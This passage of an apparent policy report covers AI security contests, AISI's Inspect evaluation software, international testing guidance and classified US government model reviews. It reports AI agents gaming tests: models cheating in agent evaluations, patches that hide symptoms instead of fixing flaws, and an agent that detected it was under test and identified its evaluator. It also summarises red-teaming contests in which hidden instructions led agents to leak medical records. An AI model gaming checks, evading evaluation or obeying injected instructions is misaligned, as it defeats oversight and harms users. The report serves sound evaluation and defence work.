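The organisers cut 42 teams to seven at a semifinal in August 2024, and each of the seven won $2 million, according to DARPA (2024). In the final a year later, the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Prizes for the two rounds totalled $22.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams using their technology in critical infrastructure software.

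Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, divided equally among the finalists. The credits lowered the cost of competing, but they probably also encouraged teams to use the donors' products. In the final, about 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one team used an open-source model that it had fine-tuned itself.

### Scoring the final

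The organisers planted 63 flaws in versions of real open-source projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a language model couldn't recall them from training data. The teams' systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help. Some tasks covered a whole project, and others covered only a recent change.

| What a system could submit | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw, which proves the flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
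| A patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether an automated warning about a flaw is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had access to the official competition database for *SoK*, the main study of the contest. They explain that the points reflect how much of a software developer's time each submission would save or waste. A patch scores more than a proof because it solves the problem, and a wrong bundle loses points because somebody would have to untangle it. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. Inaccurate teams also lost part of their score on each task, such as 6% if half their submissions were wrong and 13% if 60% were.

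The organisers arrived at this design partly by correcting a mistake in the semifinal, where a system could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved the flaw existed. That rule penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams. They also held three unscored practice rounds, which gave organisers and teams a chance to find faults in their own systems.

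### What the finalists achieved

DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. Of those 63, the teams together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and a DARPA podcast still use the old total, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. One sentence in the corrected announcement also mistakenly gives 68% as the share of *identified* flaws that teams patched, when the correct share is 80%.

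The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of them patched, across ten projects. A daily.dev summary of a post by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives 27 confirmed flaws. The count of 25 is the best documented.

DARPA's most quoted figure, a cost of about $152 per task, probably covers only language models and not cloud computing. The slides define a task as one successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, and put total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. If the $152 included cloud computing, there would have to be more than 2,300 successes, but the points in Zhang and colleagues' study imply roughly 390 to 690 scoring successes. DARPA would have to have counted large numbers of duplicates to reach the higher total.

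The cost per distinct flaw is a more useful figure for a buyer. Dividing the full $359,000 by 79 flaws (54 planted and 25 real) gives about $4,500 each. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, since bug bounties can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it excludes the prize money and the cost of two years of development.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a partner of the British taskforce in 2023, came second with 219.4, and the security company Theori came third with 210.7. Theori would have come second without the accuracy penalties.

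The scores are a poor guide to which team had the best methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems both stalled partway through, probably because one very large project filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied standard techniques and kept running would have finished in the top three. Several of them belonged to the winning team, but this finding does not make that team's methods look better.

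### Whether anyone used the systems afterwards

Finalists had to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reported that all seven systems remained "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them, partly because they relied on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. In the final, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may have one computer.

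Chin and colleagues had some reason to stress the problem, because they were proposing a remedy, OSS-CRS. It is a common framework for running the systems and combining parts of them. OpenSSF adopted it in April 2026, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026). OpenSSF now also hosts FuzzingBrain, which grew out of the fourth-placed entry, and has accepted a third tool.

These tools have found real flaws since the contest. Summaries of OpenSSF posts on daily.dev credit OSS-CRS with 25 flaws in 16 projects and FuzzingBrain with 62 flaws in 26 projects. OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) describes teams finding bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system. Most of the people using the tools seem to be the ones who built them. There is much less evidence that maintainers run them routinely on their own software.

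General-purpose models may also shorten the useful life of these systems. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026, and Zhang and colleagues call its performance "striking". They expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but they still expect the contest's methods to help because conventional tools can catch a language model's mistakes.

### Gray Swan's contest for attacking AI agents

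DARPA's contestants used AI to secure software, while participants in a 2025 contest sponsored by AISI attacked AI models. Gray Swan, one of AISI's contractors, ran the contest on its public website from 8 March to 6 April. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations, for example by getting an agent to reveal another patient's medical records. The contest covered 22 models, some of them unreleased, and hid the models' names from participants.

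AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers contributed. According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people shared $171,800 in prizes, and the top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. An automated judge made the first decision on each entry. AISI helped calibrate that judge and ruled on appeals, and CAISI, under its earlier name, was a co-judge.

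Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 situations, and about 62,000 attempts succeeded. Beaumont reported these successes as "vulnerabilities", but many must have exploited the same weakness, because there were only 968 combinations of model and situation, with an average of about 64 successes each.

The contest was thorough, but its leaderboard also seems to have hit a ceiling. The top five participants tied at 924 breaks each and were ranked by speed, so the scores no longer separated the best attackers by skill. Since 924 is exactly 21 times 44, they had probably beaten all 44 situations on 21 of the models.

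*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers from Gray Swan and AISI, reports that every model failed repeatedly in every situation. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on others, so different companies' products probably share weaknesses. By the paper's measure, instructions hidden in material the agents read, such as documents or web pages, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

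The contest also gave developers a reason to take part, because the sponsoring companies received the full set of attacks and could use them to test their next models. But the published results left seven of the 22 models anonymous at their developers' request, so customers couldn't use the table to compare every product. AISI's funding apparently didn't allow it to insist on naming every model.

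A smaller follow-up contest in late 2025 had a prize pool of $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. This time an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and, in most situations, gave the user no sign of it. The organisers named all 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

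AISI and CAISI received the complete data, while each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements. An institute can therefore learn a good deal from a contest it doesn't run. The contest has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August, with both institutes as partners.

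### What carries over to testing AI models

DARPA's organisers knew how many flaws they had planted and where, so they could count the ones that every team missed, which is the number a defender most needs. In a red-teaming contest, nobody knows how many ways there are to break a model. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a low success rate may only mean that nobody with the right skills tried. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results.

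Dangerous capabilities are even harder to score. Organisers can check whether a model broke into a practice network, because the network records what happened, but they can't responsibly ask entrants to prove that a model helped them make a pathogen. They would have to score safer substitute tasks instead, and experts would disagree about how much those tasks reveal.

Competitions to find hidden goals in AI models raise a similar problem. An organiser could train a model to pursue a secret goal and give the prize to whoever uncovers it. The organiser would then have DARPA's advantage of knowing the answer. But a method that finds a planted goal might miss one that arose by accident in ordinary training, and the competition's scores would not show this.

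Even in software, automatic checks can pass faulty work. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI coding agents outside the contest and had experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. Between 38% and 46% of those patches were faulty. Some hid the symptom without fixing the underlying flaw, and others introduced new bugs. If automatic checks miss this much in code, an institute should be wary of a contest in which one AI model decides whether another has behaved dangerously. AISI's appeals process was a sensible precaution, although it caught only the mistakes that participants chose to contest.

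### Designing for gaming, small teams and leaks

Contestants respond to the scoring rules as written, whatever the organiser intended. In DARPA's final, a correct duplicate carried little penalty, so all seven teams submitted proofs as soon as they had them. Three teams also wrote patches for flaws they hadn't proved, and held them back until later in the round to limit the risk of a penalty. These tactics weren't cheating, but they mean the scores partly reflect skill at playing the contest. An AI model entered as a contestant may also cheat. CAISI has published examples of models cheating in tests of agents. Organisers can reduce both problems by penalising errors, keeping the final test hidden, and having people inspect winning entries before paying the winners.

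A prize also tends to favour teams that can afford to lose. DARPA reduced this bias by paying all seven semifinal winners a year before the final and by covering computing costs. FuzzingBrain's team, one of the smallest, came fourth with a system whose code was more than 90% AI-written. Still, the contest took two years, and 35 of the 42 semifinal teams received no finalist's award. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track with tight limits on computing, which would help small teams and produce tools that ordinary maintainers can run. Gray Swan's contest was much easier to enter because participants attacked the models through a web page.

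Publicity attracts entrants, but it can spoil the test. Once DARPA publishes its planted flaws, a later contest will need new ones. Gray Swan and its partners released the software for their follow-up contest but only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which targeted an open-weight model and none of which worked on closed ones. Withholding the rest protects the test and avoids giving attackers a ready-made collection, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check. For biological or chemical risks, an institute would probably have to restrict the contest to vetted entrants, which would defeat much of the purpose of a prize.

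A test can also become obsolete without leaking. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. A two-year contest with a fixed goal is risky when models improve this quickly. Repeated short rounds with new tasks, like those Gray Swan now runs, suit AI models better.

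### Britain's £25 million challenge fund

The UK's October 2026 spending plans include a £25 million "challenge fund" for British AI and cybersecurity innovators. It is part of the £60 million National Cyber Shield, which NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", meaning cyber defence by AI agents. HM Treasury has announced no technical goal, scoring method or prize for the fund. It may award grants, as AISI's Challenge Fund did, rather than prizes like DARPA's challenges. The announcement doesn't give AISI a role in running the fund.

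Another British scheme is closer to a competition on AI security, although it awards contracts instead of prizes. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes four contests launched that August, including one with the National Cyber Security Centre on testing the security and resilience of AI agents. Winners can receive some money upfront and keep the intellectual property they create, and the government becomes an early customer. By contrast, DARPA's finalists had to give their systems away and then look for users.

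## How do shared testing tools and joint exercises shape other evaluators' work?

AISI released Inspect, its testing software, for free in spring 2024, under an open-source licence that lets anyone use, copy and change the code. Unlike DARPA's finalists, AISI didn't have to look for a first user, because it runs many of its own tests on Inspect. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, hoped the software would be "a building block for AI safety institutes, research organisations and academia", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*.

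### A small test in Inspect

The online manual for AISI's *Inspect* includes an example test of whether a model can tell what somebody else believes. In one question, Hannah and Noah go onto a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The right answer is the pantry, since she put it there.

An evaluator needs a dataset, a solver and a scorer to run the test. The dataset is a table of questions and correct answers. The solver is the procedure that produces the model's answer. Here it asks the model to reason step by step, collects the answer, and then has the model criticise its own work. The scorer compares the final answer with the correct one.

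Hannah's question is harmless because the model only writes text. If the evaluator also let the model write and run programs, perhaps to keep track of who had seen what, those programs should run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the evaluator's other computers. UK AISI wrote its own sandbox plug-ins for Inspect because existing ones had important limitations. Some could run code securely but gave the model no access to files or the internet.

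Inspect then saves a log with the overall results and the individual answers, so that somebody else can check what happened.

### How the scorer and the token budget change the result

Suppose a model answers Hannah's question three times, in different words. The table shows how three possible scorers would mark the same answers.

| Model's answer | Must be exactly "pantry" | Must contain "pantry" | A second model judges the meaning |
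|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | Right | Right | Right |
| She moved it to the pantry, so she will look there | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The bucket, because she doesn't know it's in the pantry | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Score | 33% | 100% | 67% |

The manual's example uses a second model to mark the answers, because they are likely to be wordy. That is the best choice here, but the second model can make mistakes, so an evaluator has to compare some of its marks with a person's.

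The evaluator also decides how many tokens the model may use before the software stops it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of software engineering tasks by about 25%. A low limit reduces performance most on long tasks, which need more tokens. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimated task length at the same success rate rose to about four hours.

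The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. More tokens don't always help, though. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit.

Two evaluators who both use Inspect can publish very different scores for the same model, but they can at least find out why if they exchange logs.

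### Who uses Inspect

According to AISI, more than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, and a companion library, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made tests. AISI released an update to the library, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), in late November 2026. The project is active, but these figures don't measure how many evaluators rely on it, and some contributors may have fixed only a single line of code.

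Apollo Research's switch to Inspect is better evidence, because Apollo already had working software. It had used its own framework for about a year, running tens of thousands of test samples, and retired it in November 2024 after trying Inspect for three months. According to *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024), Apollo switched because evaluators were all solving the same problems separately, and because it had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests into the software its partners used. It hoped that others would settle on Inspect as the standard way to share tests.

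METR has used Inspect to build its own open-source platform for running evaluations in the cloud, and its staff contribute to Inspect's code. Both organisations had worked with AISI's predecessor in 2023, which may have made them more willing than others to adopt Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that independent evaluators in the United States and several other national institutes also use it.

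Inspect covers only part of the work. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the equipment an evaluator needs, with links to code where AISI has made it public. The Playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework, Inspect itself.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier tests.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, and it keeps records and controls costs.
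- Run is the researcher's workspace, including machines, data and computing power.
- Scale covers the use of supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models.

An evaluator can adopt one layer or copy the whole arrangement, which AISI calls "building their own AISI". AISI has since added smaller tools. *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces one that saves money by ending a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. *Transect* (2026) introduces another that turns the long record of an agent's actions into a single interactive report.

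### How a free tool steers without orders

In orchestration terms, Inspect is material support that evaluators can use without applying for it. A new evaluator doesn't have to spend its first months writing software to run models, contain them and record the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that if Inspect became the industry standard, it would significantly lower costs for new firms and give AISI a continuing role in shaping the field, provided the government kept paying for it. They also expect it to give British firms an advantage, since those firms could hire people already trained on the software. Evaluators in other countries may find that prospect less appealing.

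A common format also makes results easier to compare. One evaluator can run another's test without rewriting it, which removes one possible reason for their scores to differ.

Inspect's default settings also shape evaluators' work. Inspect saves a log of each run to a folder unless the user changes the setting, so even evaluators who have never thought about record-keeping end up with records. AISI has probably strengthened such habits through its bounty and its contract with Hack The Box, both of which called for work that ran on Inspect.

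This influence is limited because anyone can change Inspect's defaults, and AISI can't take the software away from an evaluator that ignores its advice. Inspect affects how evaluators run their tests much more than which dangers they study or whether they publish what they find.

### Blind spots, maintainers and leaked tests

If most evaluators use the same software, one mistake in it could distort all their results, and the matching results would look like confirmation. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that tests of agents depend on many pieces of software, leaving a lot of room for bugs. It adds that a pass rate records what a model achieved but not how.

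Bad judgement, such as AISI's former practice of giving models internet access in cyber tests, could spread in the same way. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident with Claude Mythos 5, then resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October 2026 with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI counts the incident as one of several like it across the sector, so evaluators can evidently make similar mistakes without copying AISI.

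One argument for sharing tools is that separate tools would have bugs too, with fewer people looking for them. When someone fixes a bug in Inspect, everyone who updates gets the fix. This argument is convincing for ordinary bugs but less so for errors of judgement, which no one reports as bugs. Repeating the most important tests on different software would be a fairly easy precaution.

Another worry is that Inspect depends on a few people. JJ Allaire, who created it, founded Meridian Labs, which also supported the development of Transect. Socket, a company that checks open-source software for security risks, lists only two maintainers for the Inspect package, although it has many contributors. AISI's alignment grants stalled in the year that the people who ran them left, and software development can stall in the same way. The licence offers some protection because it lets METR or anyone else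 maintain a copy, though they would then have to pay for work they now get free.

Any test in the public library can also end up in a model's training data, accidentally or deliberately. But evaluators can use public software while keeping their questions private, as AISI does for many of its cyber tests.

A model can detect that it is in a test even when the test is private, and may then behave differently. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures. If many evaluators used the same environments, a clue that revealed one test might also reveal others.

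### Guidance and a testing platform from NIST

NIST is trying another way to keep tests secret. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, launched a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under the plan in NIST (2026), organisations submit unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests without showing developers the data, then publishes the scores.

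AITE began with three tests and results from one model, although NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. The first three cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, so none is aimed at a dangerous ability such as hacking. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that a model's results may not carry over to new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing score can opt out.

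CAISI has focused on written methods. Its main guide for evaluators, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests, in which software marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the guide as a draft for voluntary use and invited comments until 31 March 2026. Other institutes were still citing the draft in July 2026.

In a companion document, NIST AI 800-3, CAISI applied a family of statistical models to the results of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases these statistical models measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques do. This helps readers judge whether a gap of a few points between two AI models is real.

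AISI has begun to address developers as well as evaluators. In September 2026 the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that serious risks now appear while companies are still developing a model, and that existing practices haven't kept up. AISI wants to work with companies on new practices that could later inform formal technical standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so a company can help to write the practices and then decline to adopt them.

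### The international network and its joint tests

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By February 2026 its name referred to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety. The new name describes its current work fairly well, since it concentrates on how to measure AI, which members can discuss without agreeing on how to regulate it.

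Members have also tested models together. In an exercise that AISI reported in July 2025, they examined AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The aim was to improve the methods for testing agents. Smaller groups of members cooperate too, as AISI and CAISI did on Kimi K3.

A joint exercise outside the network, between AISI and its contractor Irregular, better shows how such work can change practice. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organisation ran some of its own private hacking tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones.

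Both organisations found that the newer models made better use of the extra budget. In AISI's tests, about 8% of tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The two organisations used different tasks and different kinds of limit, so a quirk in one set of tests is unlikely to explain the result. The evidence would have been weaker if both had run the same test on the same software.

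AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at a little over five percentage points each, so an evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens would report a success rate of between 17% and 18%. A government could reach different conclusions about whether the model was dangerous depending on which of the three limits the evaluator used.

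Attempts at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average, so running 100 tasks ten times each would cost around $10,000 per model. AISI can easily afford that, but a small nonprofit testing many models might not be able to.

In March 2026, AISI published these results, which it had produced with one company. By July, the network's ten members were referring other evaluators to them in their shared guidance.

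### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for evaluators that run existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and it excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The excluded topics include much of the institutes' own most important work. For tests of agents, the network refers readers to a protocol by METR, among other sources, so evaluators also influence the institutes' advice.

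The network advises evaluators to mark every model by the same rules, though they may word the questions differently for different models if they want to know the best each can do. It also advises them to keep full logs, including those of any model used as a judge, and to record the exact version of the tested model and the company that hosted it. For software, it suggests Inspect or Moonshot, a Singaporean framework.

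The network's most useful rule is probably to split a test's questions by purpose. The institutes adjusted their instructions for o1 on practice tasks. An evaluator that adjusts its instructions on the same questions it uses for its reported score may exaggerate the model's ability. The network therefore suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjustments, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

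Setting questions aside for adjustments makes the final score less precise. With a 100-question test, an evaluator might have 25 questions left for the final score. If a model got about half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points, too wide to separate most competing models. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large test needs a smaller share for adjustments, but a small evaluator with a small test still has to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one.

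The network has not settled which steps an evaluator should drop when it can't do them all. France's INESIA has its own approach, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. INESIA advises evaluators to ask what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

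No evaluator appears to have publicly adopted the guidance. AISI's announcement names none, and the network has described no register, certificate or inspection that would show who follows it. The guidance was less than five months old in early December 2026, so the lack of public adopters isn't yet a sign of failure. Much of the advice is ordinary good practice, so an evaluator that meets every recommendation might have done so before the guidance was published. A clearer sign of influence would be an evaluator reporting that it had changed its methods because of the guidance, much as Apollo reported its switch to Inspect.

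Evaluators working under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a stronger reason to keep their logs and split their tests properly. The network notes that the code requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and these practices make that easier to show.

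## What can classified expertise offer developers, and what does it cost?

Inspect and the network's guidance are free to anyone, but some of the knowledge needed for thorough testing is secret. Governments have it because they build nuclear weapons, break into foreign computer systems and track the people who attack their own systems. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help with nuclear weapons or cyberattacks sometimes has to ask a government, which then largely sets the terms.

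### Why developers can't do all the testing themselves

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes most information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A company can lawfully hold this information only if the staff who handle it have security clearances and its premises meet federal rules. Most AI researchers have no clearance, and many aren't American citizens. Other laws protect what intelligence agencies know about hacking tools and the foreign groups that use them.

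A developer therefore cannot check its model's answers to some of the most important questions on its own. Suppose the model gives a detailed reply to a question about weapon design. A government weapons scientist could tell whether the reply is correct or plausible nonsense, but nobody at the company can look it up, because public sources can't show whether the model has correctly gone beyond them.

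A scientist with a security clearance can test the model in a secure facility and report a general verdict, or give the developer an unclassified description of what to block. Either way, the help has to stay fairly vague, because confirming that a particular answer is right would reveal a secret. The developer may therefore learn that its model has a problem in some area without learning which sentences caused it.

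The legal barrier is lower for biology and ordinary cybercrime, where much of the knowledge is public and developers can hire virologists and hackers. Governments still know things in these fields that companies don't. UK AISI points out that understanding how an AI ability could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific attack routes and the people who might use them. It also wants tests to imitate the likely attacker, for example by using prompts that a beginner would write. An agency that has watched real attackers can better predict what they would ask for.

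### What developers have received

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, gave the company a tool it could keep. NNSA tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, then gave the company a list of warning signs for telling worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list was written so that staff could use it without seeing the underlying secrets. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations, and the two organisations built a classifier, a program that sorts real conversations automatically. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already running it on conversations with Claude.

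CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce has a broader role. It gives a developer one route to specialists from many agencies, so the company doesn't have to negotiate with each agency separately. National Security Agency (NSA) experts took part in the 2024 test of o1, and OpenAI received the initial findings before the model's release. It isn't publicly known how much those findings depended on classified knowledge.

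AISI has a similar role in Britain, where it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Developers get AISI's test results and advice on safeguards. AISI doesn't appear to have published which of its findings drew on the security agencies, so outsiders can't judge how much the agencies' knowledge adds.

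### Executive Order 14409

These arrangements came about through separate agreements with developers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a general procedure for one kind of risk, hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build classified benchmarks for models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the country's main codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, decides which models are covered after consulting the White House and other agencies.

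A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences early. General release presumably comes after that.

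The 30 days are only part of the possible delay, because the order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision on coverage and no limit on how long the trusted partners may have the model to themselves. Yet 30 days is not much time for testing. AISI's 2024 pilot would have needed at least five weeks to take a model through all three of its tiers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, lists ways the procedure could miss a risk, including a review that is too short, major developers declining to take part, and NSA criteria that are too narrow.

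The order does not require developers to join, and one clause bars the procedure from being read as authority for compulsory licensing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless stresses how much the order sets up while remaining "voluntary in form". The firm also describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release, which overlooks the agreements CAISI had announced a month earlier.

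Developers get some help in return. The government may share its assessments with them "as appropriate", but is not required to. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order also directs the NSA and other agencies to help companies secure their data centres and AI systems, possibly through shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. This may be more useful to a developer than an assessment of its model, since a foreign government that stole the model could ignore its safeguards.

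### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also decided not to publish the framework itself, which is unclassified and sets out how developers take part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

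CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

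CAISI has no public role of its own in the framework, and the order doesn't mention it. The order told the Treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries to consult several officials as they built the benchmarks and the framework. These included the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, so CAISI could have contributed through NIST. CAISI may also do some of the testing, since its own agreements with developers allow classified work. But the order gives the decision on coverage to the NSA, so CAISI is at most an adviser on that decision, even though the Commerce Department named it as industry's main point of contact.

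### The NSA's request about cryptography

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in 2026 the administration, including the NSA, also asked developers to pause research on the mathematics behind encryption, which keeps messages and payments private. The order doesn't cover this request. From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress in this research. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the results.

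Accounts differ on whether all the companies complied. VandeHei found this unclear, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that all three had paused at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic paused in October, and both said that Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They announced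 no pause and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

The statement doesn't contradict the Reuters sources, since a company can pause new research while restricting access to its old results. But it does suggest some disagreement with the government. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. If the pause covered those tests, developers would know less about how their next models could help criminals.

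If the Reuters sources are right, an informal request got three competitors to stop research that looked promising within months, without a new law or published order. It may have helped that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that decisions about such research were rightly the government's to make. It may also have helped that the companies themselves depend on the threatened encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

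The government had also shown that it could compel developers as well as ask them. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", though without naming them, and compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. If these accounts are right, some of what happens to developers isn't voluntary, although the order uses that word. The order's licensing clause limits only what the order itself authorises, and officials may have other powers.

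An informal request is fast, but no public text defines which research must stop, when it can resume or what happens to a company that refuses. Developers can't easily challenge such a request in court, and outsiders can't tell whether every company has interpreted it the same way.

The NSA is considering firmer rules, according to Geo News. The rules could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, let the NSA see significant findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

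The story also describes frustration among researchers. One source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and noted estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would use up about two-thirds of the American lead, assuming Chinese companies were working on the same problem. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This objection is strong against keeping the discoveries secret for good, but weaker against a short delay, provided that banks and software companies use the time to replace the encryption.

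### Unchecked results and excluded evaluators

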